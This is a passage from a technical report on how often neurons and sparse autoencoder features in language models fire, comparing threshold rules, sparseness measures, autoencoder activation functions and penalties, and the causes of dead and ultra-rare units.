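A₀ is the level that each curve approaches with unlimited data, and the other constants differ between models. Between 10 and 100 billion tokens, the fitted curves for the models with 0.8 billion parameters fall from 10.0% to 8.5% for ReLU and rise from 32.6% to 37.7% for SiLU, with limits of about 7% and 38%. A larger ReLU model, with 2.4 billion parameters, had a limit of about 6.5%, and software that skips inactive neurons ran it 4.1 times as fast as software that computes all of them. Luo and colleagues found the two kinds of model about equally good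 on their benchmarks, a slightly better result for ReLU than Lomeli and colleagues reported.

A rule of this kind measures how much a neuron contributes to the output, not how well it detects something in the input. A neuron that outputs 0.05 on every token of Arabic script and zero elsewhere detects the script perfectly, but CETT may never count it as active. A neuron that outputs a large constant on every token contributes a lot even though it detects nothing.

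The 1% limit also applies to an average over all the text, so the average loss can rise by ln 1.01, or about 0.01 per token. If one token in a thousand is Arabic, the loss on each Arabic token could in principle rise by almost 10 without exceeding the limit. That rise is about as large as the loss from guessing at random among 20,000 tokens. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the validation text and that the right tolerance may differ between tasks. When they allowed a 5% rise in perplexity, average scores fell by 2.2 points on reading comprehension and by only 0.5 on common-sense reasoning.

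CETT avoids the scale problem. Doubling a neuron's output vector while halving its up branch leaves every **n**ᵢ unchanged, so the count stays the same. A fixed cut-off on the product would give a lower frequency after this change, because the product is halved.

### Fixing the frequency in advance

Another approach is to choose how often units should fire and set the threshold to match. Network Dissection, a 2017 method for labelling units in image-recognition networks, set each unit's threshold so that only the top 0.5% of its activations exceeded it. Researchers call this a quantile threshold.

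A quantile threshold removes the effect of the bias in the GELU example. The top 0.5% of outputs are those above 2.56 when the mean pre-activation is 0, and those above 0.41 when it is −2. Both thresholds select the same tokens, because shifting every pre-activation by the same amount doesn't change the ranking. Quantile thresholds therefore make it easy to compare what different units respond to most strongly.

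Fixing the share makes the frequency uninformative, since every unit then has the same one. The chosen share can also be too large or too small for a particular unit. If a ReLU neuron is above zero on only 0.1% of tokens, the other 0.4% of tokens in its top 0.5% are all tied at zero. For a neuron that responds to something present on 5% of tokens, the top 0.5% can include at most a tenth of them.

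Liu and colleagues set one cut-off per layer instead of one per neuron. They choose it so that a set share of the layer's activations on sample text falls below it, then keep it fixed. The layer's average frequency on similar text is therefore known in advance, but individual neurons can fire more or less often, and the average can change on different text.

Top-k counts the same share of neurons as active on every token, so whether a neuron counts depends on the others in its layer. Szatkowski and colleagues use a related rule, top-p, which keeps the largest activations on each token until their sizes add up to at least a fraction p of the total. With p = 0.75 and activations of 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, the rule keeps 4 and 2, because 6 is three quarters of 8. With activations of 1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, it keeps the 1 and one of the 0.2s. The rule therefore counts an activation of 0.2 as active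 on the second token but an activation of 1 as silent on the first. This is sensible for testing what a layer can do without, but it makes a single neuron's frequency hard to interpret.

### Different concepts at different levels

All of these rules treat a larger activation as more of the same thing, although CETT also takes the whole layer into account. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, present evidence that treating larger activations this way can be wrong. They recorded activations in Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-2 and two other models on text with labels such as "sports" or "business". Their "neurons" are entries of the models' hidden vectors, not feed-forward neurons, so they have no activation function and no off state.

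For units that responded strongly to a topic, the activations for each topic formed a roughly bell-shaped cluster, and the clusters had different centres with limited overlap. One unit in Llama had middling activations on science and technology news. The stories also included sports and world news near the lower edge of that cluster, and business near the upper edge. For units that responded weakly, the clusters overlapped almost completely.

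Haider and colleagues tested two ways of removing one topic from the model. In the first, they always set the topic's neurons to zero. In the second, they did so only when a neuron's activation fell within a certain number of standard deviations of its mean for that topic. The second method did less damage to the other topics, by up to 25 percentage points across their settings and up to 14 in Llama.

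The evidence that the clusters are bell-shaped is weaker than the evidence that they differ, but the separation between them doesn't depend on their exact shape. Haider and colleagues count a cluster as normal if its cumulative distribution stays within 0.1 of the normal curve's, and nearly all clusters pass. But a Laplace distribution, which has a much sharper peak and heavier tails, would pass too, because its cumulative distribution is never more than about 0.06 away from that of a normal distribution with the same variance.

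A count above a threshold can mislead when a neuron responds to different topics at different activation levels. Suppose topics A and B each make up 10% of tokens, with activations centred on 1 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and the neuron's activation is 0 on all other tokens. A threshold of 0.5 gives a frequency of 19.5%, and a threshold of 1.5 gives 10%, mostly from B. No threshold selects mostly A, because any threshold low enough to include A's tokens also includes B's. Counting activations between 0.5 and 1.5 includes about 90% of A's tokens and 5% of B's.

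### Measures without a threshold

Skewness and kurtosis summarise how rarely and how strongly a unit responds, without requiring a threshold for counting it as active. Skewness is the average cubed distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations, and is positive when a few activations lie far above the rest. Kurtosis uses the fourth power instead, so it is large when a few activations lie far from the mean in either direction. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3.

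Neuroscientists often use a third measure, named after Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls. For a unit with responses r,

$$a = \frac{(\text{mean of } r)^2}{\text{mean of } r^2}$$

If the unit responds with a fixed value c on a share f of the inputs and with 0 on the rest, its mean response is cf and its mean square response is c²f. The measure is then c²f²/c²f = f, the activation frequency. In *The relative advantages of sparse versus distributed encoding for associative neuronal networks*, Rolls and Treves (1990) used a for the share of input fibres that fire at all in a stored pattern, and the formula extends that definition to graded responses. The lifetime sparseness index defined earlier is a rescaled version of 1 − a. *The Role of Architectural and Learning Constraints in Neural Network Models* applies the measure to the hidden units of artificial networks.

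The measures agree with the frequency, or with each other, only in special cases:

| Unit | Share of tokens above 0 | Treves–Rolls | Skewness | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off, fires on 1% of tokens | 1% | 0.01 | 9.8 | 98 |
| On/off, fires on 99% of tokens | 99% | 0.99 | −9.8 | 98 |
| ReLU, standard normal pre-activation | 50% | 0.32 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Exponentially distributed activations | 100% | 0.50 | 2 | 9 |

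Kurtosis doesn't distinguish a unit that almost never fires from one that almost always does, though skewness does. It also doesn't measure how many units fire at once, so a layer full of high-kurtosis units may still have many active on each token.

The Treves–Rolls measure is usually lower than the fraction of activations above zero, because weak responses add little to it. For the eight activations in the report's first worked example, whose frequency was 25% or 12.5% depending on the threshold, the measure is 14%.

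The measure was designed for firing rates, which can't be negative. Suppose a gated neuron has a product of +1 on half of its tokens and −1 on the other half. Its mean is zero, so it gets the lowest possible score, 0, even though its product is never zero. Taking absolute values first would give it a score of 1.

It is also sensitive to a constant background level, which skewness and kurtosis ignore. Rolls, in *Cortical coding*, reports recordings from 14 neurons in the visual cortex of macaques shown 23 faces and 45 other images. The average score fell from 0.65 to 0.33 when the experimenters subtracted each neuron's spontaneous firing rate, meaning its rate with no image present. Rolls adds that at least ten times as many neurons in the area didn't respond to any of the 68 images, so the figure for the whole area would be far lower, and that all such scores depend strongly on the set of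 images. Choosing a baseline to subtract is much like choosing a threshold. A SiLU neuron in a language model can't be recorded without an input, so it isn't obvious what its baseline should be.

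## How does the design of a sparse autoencoder fix how often its features fire?

The frequencies of a sparse autoencoder's features add up to L0, the average number of features active per token, so their average is L0 divided by the number of features. Designers set this average by choosing the number of features and by setting L0, either directly or by adjusting a penalty during training. With an L0 of 64, the average frequency is 0.39% in an autoencoder with 16,384 features and 0.006% in one with 1,048,576.

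For four layers of each Gemma 3 model, McDougall and colleagues trained autoencoders of four widths (numbers of features), with three target values of L0. An autoencoder that meets its target has this average frequency:

| Number of features | L0 = 10 | L0 = 50 | L0 = 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.061% | 0.31% | 0.92% |
| 65,536 | 0.015% | 0.076% | 0.23% |
| 262,144 | 0.0038% | 0.019% | 0.057% |
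| 1,048,576 | 0.00095% | 0.0048% | 0.014% |

The largest average frequency is 960 times the smallest, even though all are for the same layer of the same model. The average therefore gives no information about the model, and only the spread around it can. The spread is limited too, because the frequencies of all features sum to L0, so at most 10 × L0 features can each fire on more than 10% of tokens. For an L0 of 64 that is 640 features, which is 3.9% of a dictionary of 16,384 features but only 0.06% of a dictionary of 1,048,576.

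### What switches a feature on

The common designs all compute a pre-activation zᵢ for each feature i, and they differ in the rule that turns it into an activation aᵢ. For ReLU, which Bricken and colleagues used, the rule is

$$a_i = \max(0, z_i)$$

A ReLU feature switches on when its own pre-activation is positive, regardless of the other features on that token. Sparsity comes from an L1 penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the activations to the training loss. If a single feature has a direction of length 1 and should contribute strength s to the reconstruction, training minimises (s − a)² + λa, where a is the feature's activation. The best a is s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. The penalty therefore switches off weak features, but it also makes every remaining activation too small by λ/2.

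This shrinkage makes it hard for a ReLU feature to have both the right frequency and the right strength. Suppose a concept occurs on 1% of tokens, and its feature's pre-activation averages 5 on those tokens and −1 on all others, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The feature fires on nearly all of the 1%, but also on 16% of the other tokens, so its frequency is 16.7%. Lowering its bias by 2 cuts the frequency to 1.1%, but also lowers its typical activation on the concept from 5 to 3.

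Gated autoencoders separate the two jobs. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, gave each feature two weighted sums, g to decide whether it fires and m to set how strongly:

$$a_i = \mathbf{1}[g_i > 0]\cdot\max(0, m_i)$$

The symbol **1**[…] is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training applies the L1 penalty to the gate g, so m can take the right size. As before, whether a feature fires depends only on its own sums.

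Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, got a similar effect from a single sum by giving each feature its own learned threshold θᵢ. They call the rule JumpReLU:

$$a_i = z_i\cdot\mathbf{1}[z_i > \theta_i]$$

In the example above, a threshold of 2 gives a frequency of 1.1% and leaves the activations at about 5. A Gated autoencoder whose two sums share their weights is equivalent to a JumpReLU autoencoder, though the two are trained differently. JumpReLU autoencoders usually have an L0 penalty, which adds λ to the loss for each active feature, whatever its strength. For a single feature of strength s, leaving it off adds s² to the reconstruction error and switching it on adds λ to the penalty, so it should fire when s exceeds √λ.

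A tiny change in the threshold θ usually doesn't change the loss on a given token, so ordinary gradient descent can't train θ. The average loss over many tokens does have a slope, because some pre-activations lie close to the threshold. Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimate this slope from the tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around θ.

TopK, already described for neurons, works the same way on a feature's pre-activations. It needs no penalty and no learned threshold:

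$$a_i = z_i\cdot\mathbf{1}[z_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest on this token}]$$

Whether a TopK feature fires on a token therefore depends on the other features' pre-activations as well as its own. A pre-activation of 2 makes the feature fire only on tokens where fewer than k other features have larger pre-activations. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) instead keeps the n × k largest pre-activations across a batch of n tokens, so one token can have many active features and another almost none. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes the difference as one between a separate sparsity constraint on each token and a common constraint on the whole batch.

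An invented example with four features and two tokens shows how the rules divide up the same total number of firings. The pre-activations of features A to D are 5, 4, 3 and 0.5 on the first token, and 1, 0.8, 0.3 and −0.2 on the second. The JumpReLU thresholds are 2, 0.6, 3.5 and 0.4.

| Rule | Active on token 1 | Active on token 2 | Frequencies of A, B, C, D | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A, B, C, D | A, B, C | 100%, 100%, 100%, 50% | 3.5 |
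| TopK, k = 2 | A, B | A, B | 100%, 100%, 0%, 0% | 2 |
| BatchTopK, k = 2 | A, B, C | A | 100%, 50%, 50%, 0% | 2 |
| JumpReLU | A, B, D | B | 50%, 100%, 0%, 50% | 2 |

Under BatchTopK, whether feature A fires on the second token depends on the first token. If the first token had one more pre-activation above 1, A would not fire on the second. Under TopK, B fires on the second token only because the rule has to fill two places. For example, the post *BatchTopK a simple improvement for TopK SAEs* points out that a TopK autoencoder with k = 32 still activates 32 features on the start-of-text token. Whichever features rank highest fill such places, which raises their frequencies but gives little information about what they detect.

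Which features compete to be active can also depend on the hardware. In McDougall and colleagues' BatchTopK experiments, each processor held some of the features and selected its own share of the active ones, so features on different processors never competed.

### The comparison of Gated, TopK and JumpReLU

In their JumpReLU paper, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained Gated, TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, and counted how often each feature fired on about 10 million tokens. The TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders consistently had more features active on over 10% of tokens than the Gated ones. The JumpReLU autoencoders had about as many of these features as the TopK ones, or fewer.

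In every autoencoder, under 0.06% of the features, and at most 78, fired on over 10% of tokens. They can still account for a much larger share of the firings. If an autoencoder had 78 of them, more than 7.8 would be active on the average token. Every autoencoder in the comparison had an L0 (the average number of features active per token) below 100, so the 78 would account for more than 7.8% of its firings.

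With a cut-off of 1% instead of 10%, the Gated autoencoders had about as many frequent features as the JumpReLU ones, and considerably more where reconstruction was best. The design of the comparison probably explains some of this. Rajamanoharan and colleagues plotted the counts against the damage to the language model's predictions when the reconstruction replaces the original vector. A Gated autoencoder needs more active features (a higher L0) than a JumpReLU one to do equally little damage, so at the same level of damage its features fire more often on average. That higher average should also have produced more Gated features above 10%, which makes their shortage there more convincing.

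The penalties may explain that shortage. Under L1, a feature that fires strongly on a third of all tokens adds a large amount to the loss on each of those tokens. Under L0, each firing adds the same λ, whether strong or weak. TopK adds no penalty, so the only drawback of a firing is that it takes a place another feature could have had.

### Penalties on frequent features

Averaged over a batch, the L0 penalty is λ times the sum of the features' frequencies in that batch. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that the penalty is therefore indifferent to the spread, since one feature firing on 10% of tokens costs exactly as much as ten features firing on 1% each. They tried a penalty that also depends on the square of each frequency:

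$$\lambda\sum_{i}\hat f_i\left(1+\frac{\hat f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

Here f̂ᵢ is the share of the batch's tokens on which feature i fires, and f₀ is a constant that sets the frequency at which the extra penalty becomes important. With f₀ = 0.1, the penalty is 1% larger than the plain L0 penalty for a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens, twice as large for one at 10%, and six times as large for one at 50%. The single feature at 10% now has a penalty of 0.20λ, and the ten features at 1% have a combined penalty of 0.11λ.

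A simpler penalty would use only the squares, λ Σ f̂ᵢ². Smith and colleagues argue that this would barely penalise features that fire rarely, so the histogram would lose both its low and high ends and cluster around the average. Keeping the plain L0 term avoids that.

They tested the new penalty on 131,000-feature autoencoders for layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with f₀ set to 0.1 and 0.01. It removed most features that fired more than 10% of the time and left the rest of the frequency histogram nearly unchanged, particularly when f₀ was 0.1. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than with the plain L0 penalty, but still compared favourably with TopK and Gated autoencoders. The JumpReLU paper had raised the possibility that removing frequent features would eliminate JumpReLU's whole advantage over Gated autoencoders, but this did not happen on this layer.

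It is less clear whether the penalty improves anything. Smith and colleagues list several doubts, including that it may just split one frequent, hard-to-interpret feature into several less frequent ones that are equally hard to interpret. A reader commenting on *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, which describes the penalty, made the stronger objection that some frequent features might be the axes of a space the model uses on most tokens, in which case splitting them would make the autoencoder a less faithful description of the model even if interpretability scores rose. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* gives this some support by showing that most high-frequency features come in pairs that point in opposite directions and never fire together.

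McDougall and colleagues nevertheless adopted a version of the penalty for Gemma Scope 2. Their main penalty holds L0 near a target L0*:

$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L_0^*}\,\big(L_0 - L_0^*\big)^2$$

A second penalty applies to features that fire often. With an aggressive setting, no features fired on more than 10% of tokens in 50,000 passages of 1,024 tokens each. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every released model has this penalty, so users can't see what it made worse by comparing a Gemma Scope 2 autoencoder with an otherwise identical one trained without it.

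Other penalties act on features that rarely fire. In a January 2025 update on its Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic described JumpReLU autoencoders with a small extra loss for each feature that doesn't fire. The loss grows with the distance between the feature's pre-activation and its threshold, and Anthropic found it extremely helpful in reducing dead features. The company also replaced the L0 penalty with one based on tanh, which rises with an activation's strength but levels off, so a very strong firing is penalized little more than a moderately strong one.

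### Nested training, and a different rule in use

Some newer autoencoders are trained to reconstruct each input several times, using sets of features of different sizes. Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets to Preserve Interpretability*, trained a TopK autoencoder with 65,536 features and k = 128 on Gemma 2 2B. Their loss averages the reconstruction errors from using only the strongest feature on a token, the two strongest, and so on up to 128. The strongest feature is therefore used in all 128 reconstructions, while the weakest of the 128 is used in only one.

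Compared with ordinary training at the same k, this hierarchical loss shifted the distribution of firing frequencies towards lower values and produced more features with strong activations. The average frequency is 128/65,536, or 0.195%, in both cases, so if most features fire less often, some of the others must fire more often.

Matryoshka training puts the features into nested groups by their position in a list. The first few thousand features have to give a decent reconstruction alone, then a longer stretch of the list, then all of them. McDougall and colleagues expected the early features to fire more often, because a feature's value for reconstruction is its frequency multiplied by how much it helps when it fires. Their measurements agreed, although the features were not in strict order of frequency. *A Bunch of Matryoshka SAEs*, which announces autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 models,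 gives this as a reason for keeping the first groups small, which makes the most frequent features easier to study. The first features in such an autoencoder therefore fire often partly because of their position in the list.

Researchers often also change the rule after training. A BatchTopK feature's activation depends on whatever else is in the batch, which is awkward when someone wants to study one sentence. BatchTopK autoencoders therefore usually switch to a fixed threshold in use. *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* sets it to the average, over batches, of the smallest activation that survived:

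$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{\text{batches}}\big[\min\{a : a > 0\}\big]$$

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a paper on features that stay active over longer stretches of text, uses BatchTopK to train all its autoencoders and a single threshold afterwards. McDougall and colleagues describe a version with a separate threshold for each feature, matched to that feature's activations during training. A single threshold roughly preserves L0, and therefore the average frequency, but individual features may fire more or less often than they did in training. Separate thresholds can also preserve each feature's frequency.

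Balagansky and colleagues measured how a fixed threshold affects reconstruction in autoencoders trained with 64 active features per token, or up to 128 for the hierarchical one. They chose each threshold so that 64 features would be active on average. The share of variance explained fell from 0.8577 to 0.8511 for TopK, rose by 0.0013 for BatchTopK and hardly changed for the hierarchical autoencoder. The small loss for TopK is plausible because the number of active features does not vary during TopK training.

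Changing k affects frequencies far more. If a user trains with k = 128 and then keeps only the top 32, the average frequency falls to a quarter of what it was, from 0.195% to 0.049%. In Balagansky and colleagues' tests, the number of features firing on fewer than one token in 100,000 also rose as k fell, and faster for ordinary BatchTopK than for the hierarchical autoencoder. These features hadn't changed since training, but they rarely rank among the strongest few on any token, so a lower k usually excludes them.

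### Comparing autoencoders

Two autoencoders with the same target L0 may have quite different actual values. TopK and BatchTopK give the chosen L0 by construction, but with a JumpReLU penalty the designer has to search for the right penalty coefficient λ. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) calls this search resource-intensive. To address this, McDougall and colleagues penalise the distance from a target L0, while *SynthSAEBench* adjusts the penalty automatically during training until L0 reaches the target, for both L1 and JumpReLU autoencoders.

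An autoencoder trained toward a target L0 can still miss it. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports JumpReLU autoencoders trained with random noise added to their pre-activations and a target L0 of 256. At the two highest noise levels L0 was 122 and 203, and at another level it was 30% above the target. An autoencoder with an L0 of 122 has less than half the intended average frequency, which could be mistaken for a finding about rare features. The paper therefore compares only the JumpReLU runs that reached an L0 between 240 and 320.

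If two autoencoders have the same achieved L0 and the same number of features, and researchers count firings on the same text using each autoencoder's own firing rule, a difference between their histograms reflects a real difference in how they divide up the firings. That difference may still come from the activation function or the penalty instead of the language model. When the sizes differ, the same percentage means different things. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained JumpReLU autoencoders for Qwen3 models with 16K and 65K features and target L0s of 80 and 160. The average frequency is 0.49% with 16K features and a target of 80, and 0.24% with 65K features and a target of 160, so a feature with a frequency of 0.35% is below average in the first and above average in the second.

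The usual 10% cut-off for dense features has the same problem. With an L0 of 64, the cut-off is about 26 times the average firing frequency in an autoencoder with 16,384 features and about 1,640 times the average in one with 1,048,576.

A study that has to compare autoencoders of different sizes can correct for frequency. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) measures how reliably a feature fires on text similar to the text that activates it. Wider autoencoders scored lower on average, but their features also fire less often, and that alone might have explained the gap. The paper reweighted the features to control for this difference, and average scores still declined with width.

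Feature frequencies are also hard to compare between language models when their autoencoders were trained differently. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released JumpReLU autoencoders for Gemma 2 that have dense features, some of which *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* later studied. The Gemma Scope 2 histograms for Gemma 3 show no features with a frequency above 10%. This doesn't show that Gemma 3 has fewer concepts that apply to a large share of tokens, because its autoencoders were trained with a penalty designed to remove high-frequency features.

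## What does it mean when a unit almost never fires?

A frequency near zero can mean three things. The unit may respond to something rare, such as a language that makes up a tiny share of the text. It may be broken, so that nothing activates it or it fires only by accident. Or it may work well but respond to something the sample doesn't contain, just as a neuron that detects Python error messages wouldn't fire on Victorian novels.

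The count is the same in all three cases, so we need other evidence to tell them apart. Counting on more text, and on different kinds of text, makes it less likely that the sample lacked whatever triggers the unit, though a unit that never fires in N tokens could still have a frequency of up to about 3/N. If the unit fires a few times, we can read those tokens and see whether they have anything in common.

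When a unit never fires, its weights can still help explain why. A ReLU neuron fires only when its pre-activation, **w**·**x** + b, is positive, and **w**·**x** can't exceed the length of **w** times the length of **x**. If no input vector is longer than 10 and the weight vector has length 2, the weighted sum is at most 20, so a neuron with a bias of −25 can't fire on any text. A neuron with a bias of −15 could fire under this bound, but there may be no text whose input vector points close enough to the direction of **w**.

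It also helps to record how close a silent neuron came to firing. If its pre-activations follow a normal distribution centred 5.5 standard deviations below zero, it should fire about once in 50 million tokens, so it might fire in a longer count. At 10 standard deviations below zero, it would fire about once in 10²³ tokens. Real distributions often have heavier tails, so these rates are rough estimates.

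### Dead neurons

In the best-known count of dead neurons, from 2023, Voita and colleagues ran Meta's OPT models, which use ReLU, over more than 20 million tokens of encyclopedia articles, legal texts, medical abstracts, European Parliament proceedings, mathematics problems and code. In the largest model, with 66 billion parameters, more than 70% of the neurons in some layers were dead. The dead neurons were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. In the layers with the most dead neurons, the remaining neurons also fired least often.

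Voita and colleagues suggested that early layers mostly handle shallow patterns such as particular words. The number of these patterns is limited, so in a large model many of them can have their own neuron. Later layers handle more varied meanings and have no spare neurons. They left open whether the silent neurons were truly dead, and argued that finding that these neurons respond to very rare patterns would further support their explanation. That seems right, but neurons that can't fire aren't dedicated to anything, and a layer with many of them has fewer usable neurons than its size suggests.

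Later work on ReLU models followed neurons through training. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, trained a six-layer model with 32,768 neurons per layer. They checked which neurons fired at least once in a batch of 8,192 tokens:

| Share of the layer's neurons | First layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Active in the first training batch | 97.0% | 87.5% |
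| Switched off during training | 83.8% | 3.8% |
| Switched on during training | 0.05% | 12.2% |
| Active at the end | 13.2% | 95.6% |

Most neurons in the first layer stopped firing, as in OPT, but in the last layer more neurons started firing than stopped. A silent ReLU neuron gets no training signal of its own, but it can start firing again because the layers before it keep changing. This changes its inputs, which can lift its pre-activation back above zero.

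Wild and Anderson saw very few neurons die in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, and many die soon after. This doesn't fit the explanation researchers often give, that a neuron dies when one unusual batch changes the weights so much that it never fires again. The learning rate sets the size of each weight change, so if that explanation were right, most deaths should happen while the rate is high.

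They also tested whether the silent neurons mattered. At step 50,000 of a million, they took the neurons that were silent in one batch, about 30% of the total, and held them at zero for the rest of training. Accuracy was statistically no different. When they silenced the same share of neurons at random, performance collapsed. The silent neurons therefore contributed little on average, but some may have detected rare inputs. A neuron that fires once in 10,000 tokens has a 44% chance of being silent in one such batch, and losing it would barely change overall accuracy.

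The silent neurons were not simply surplus. Wild and Anderson trained a second model whose layers had only as many neurons as the first had used. It performed substantially worse and left a similar share of its neurons silent. In the first layer, the original model used 22.7% of its 32,768 neurons, and the narrower one used 18.2% of its 7,455. Possibly only a certain fraction of random starting weights are useful to a given layer, but they did not test this further.

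A penalty on activations can also kill neurons. Cetin and colleagues found that over 30% of neurons were dead at their recommended L1 penalty, and that most had died within the first thousand training steps. Mixing a little random noise into the weights of dead neurons after every step almost eliminated them. The average number of neurons active per token stayed at 29, and mean accuracy on seven tasks was 46.6% with the noise and 46.2% without it. Both checks for dead neurons used about a million tokens, so a short sample can't explain the difference. Most of the silent neurons had died because of how training went, and a little noise made them active again.

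In models with smooth activation functions, a neuron's output is almost never exactly zero, so researchers need another test for dead neurons. *Aurora* (Dewulf, Pai and colleagues, 2026) calls a neuron dead if it persistently gets both a weak training signal and small weight updates. The paper found that Muon, a popular rule for updating weights, can give some neurons much smaller updates than others. Those neurons learn slowly and contribute little, which keeps their updates small.

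Dewulf and colleagues also found dead neurons in every published Muon-trained model they inspected, again concentrated in the early layers. In their own training runs, an update rule that gives every neuron in a layer updates of similar size prevented neuron death. This suggests that the neurons died because of how training went, not that they respond only to rare inputs. The result doesn't show whether the same is true of OPT, because OPT is older than Muon and the definition of "dead" is different.

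### The ultra-rare features

Sparse autoencoders also produce features that fire very rarely without being completely dead. In many of the histograms that Bricken and colleagues plotted, features formed the two humps described earlier, near one firing in 10 million tokens and near one in 100,000. Generally, only the features in the more frequent group made sense. The researchers had expected each feature to be either meaningful or completely dead. They named the rarer group the "ultralow density cluster" and concluded that it was probably an artifact of the autoencoder's training and not a property of the language model.

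Such features are hard to interpret, though. A feature that fires once in 10 million tokens fires about ten times in the 100 million tokens behind the feature pages, and ten examples might not be enough to recognise an unfamiliar concept. The weights gave better evidence. A plot of each feature's frequency, its bias, and the dot product of its encoder and decoder vectors separated the two groups clearly, even in runs where their frequencies overlapped.

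A fixed cut-off can wrongly count rare but interpretable features as dead. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, suggests that features active on fewer than 0.01% of tokens might count as dead, but notes that the threshold should vary with the setting. A 0.01% cut-off would discard the whole interpretable hump at one in 100,000 (0.001%). It is also higher than the average frequency in an autoencoder with 1,048,576 features and an L0 of 50, which is 0.0048%.

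Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, replicated the work on another one-layer model. About 60% of the features fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nearly all of these rare features had almost the same encoder direction, and a second training run from a different random start found that direction again. Their decoder directions looked random. On one input, 95% of them fired together. Features that detect different concepts would need different encoder directions, so the shared direction is strong evidence that these features were not detecting separate rare concepts. Removing them all barely changed how well the autoencoder worked.

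One reader of the replication proposed that these features were still in the process of dying. A feature's weights change only when it fires, so its decline slows as it fires less often. With Bricken and colleagues' batches of 8,192 tokens, a feature that fires on one token in 10 million fires about once every 1,200 training steps. The proposal fits their finding that longer training killed off more of the ultra-rare features. It also explains the shared direction, because the features would all be drifting towards the weights that make a feature fire least. But late in Nanda's training run the ultra-rare features started firing more often, which doesn't fit a steady decline.

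Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes, traced the shared direction to a few of the language model's neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The autoencoder subtracts a bias vector from its input before encoding, which leaves the entries for these neurons nearly constant. If such an entry is always about 0.5, an encoder weight of −2 lowers the pre-activation by about 1 on every token. Training that pushes a feature to fire less will therefore change these weights as well as the feature's bias.

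On this account, the L1 penalty makes features fire less and less before they find a useful decoder direction. Their weights on all the informative neurons shrink towards zero, leaving mainly the weights on the constant entries. Features in the more frequent group had similar weights on those entries, but also large weights on other neurons. The ultra-rare features would then be a by-product of the sparsity penalty, and their shared direction would have no meaning of its own.

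### Features that are dead before training starts

A constant part of the input can also switch features off before the first training step. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (Simon, Adams and Zou, 2026) investigates why identical autoencoders had almost no dead features on GPT-2 but 72% dead features on AlphaFold 3, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules.

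Let **μ** be the average of the vectors **x** over all tokens. The biases of a new autoencoder are zero, so the pre-activation of feature i with encoder weights **w**ᵢ is

$$z_i = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\boldsymbol\mu + \mathbf{w}_i\cdot(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol\mu)$$

The first term is a shift that is the same on every token, and only the second depends on the text. Simon and colleagues give the example of a vector with one entry that is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. A feature with a weight of 0.01 on the large entry gets a shift of +10 and fires on every token, while a feature with a weight of −0.01 gets a shift of −10 and never fires.

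They measure the problem with a ratio they call outlier severity:

$$\gamma = \frac{\lVert\boldsymbol\mu\rVert}{\lVert\boldsymbol\sigma\rVert}$$

Here **σ** is the list of standard deviations of the vector's entries. Encoder weights start out random, so a feature's shift is as likely to be negative as positive, and it is typically about γ times as large as the part that varies. A feature is dead if its shift is so negative that even the largest variation in N tokens can't lift it above zero. For normally distributed values, that largest variation is about C standard deviations, with C = Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N), or 4.26 for 100,000 tokens. The expected share of dead features is then

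$$P(\text{dead under ReLU}) = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right)$$

Φ is again the normal cumulative probability. A TopK feature has to do more than exceed zero, because it must also rank among the k largest of n pre-activations on at least one token. This adds a constant t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n) inside the brackets. For k = 64 and n = 8,192, the formulas give:

| Outlier severity γ | Dead at the start, ReLU | Dead at the start, TopK |
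|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

Simon and colleagues compared γ with measured death rates at initialization for 454 model-layer combinations, covering language, images, proteins and genomes. The rank correlation was 0.82 for features that never exceeded zero and 0.89 for features that never reached the top k. A correlation of 1 would mean that γ ordered the combinations perfectly. They fitted no constants to the data. The formula predicts slightly too many deaths on some layers because real activations have heavier tails than a normal distribution, so a rare extreme token can activate a feature that would otherwise be dead.

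The predicted share of features that look dead also depends on how many tokens are counted. With 10 million tokens instead of 100,000, C rises to 5.2, and the share at γ = 4 under ReLU falls from 14% to 10%. About a third of the features that never fired in the shorter count would therefore fire at least once in the longer one.

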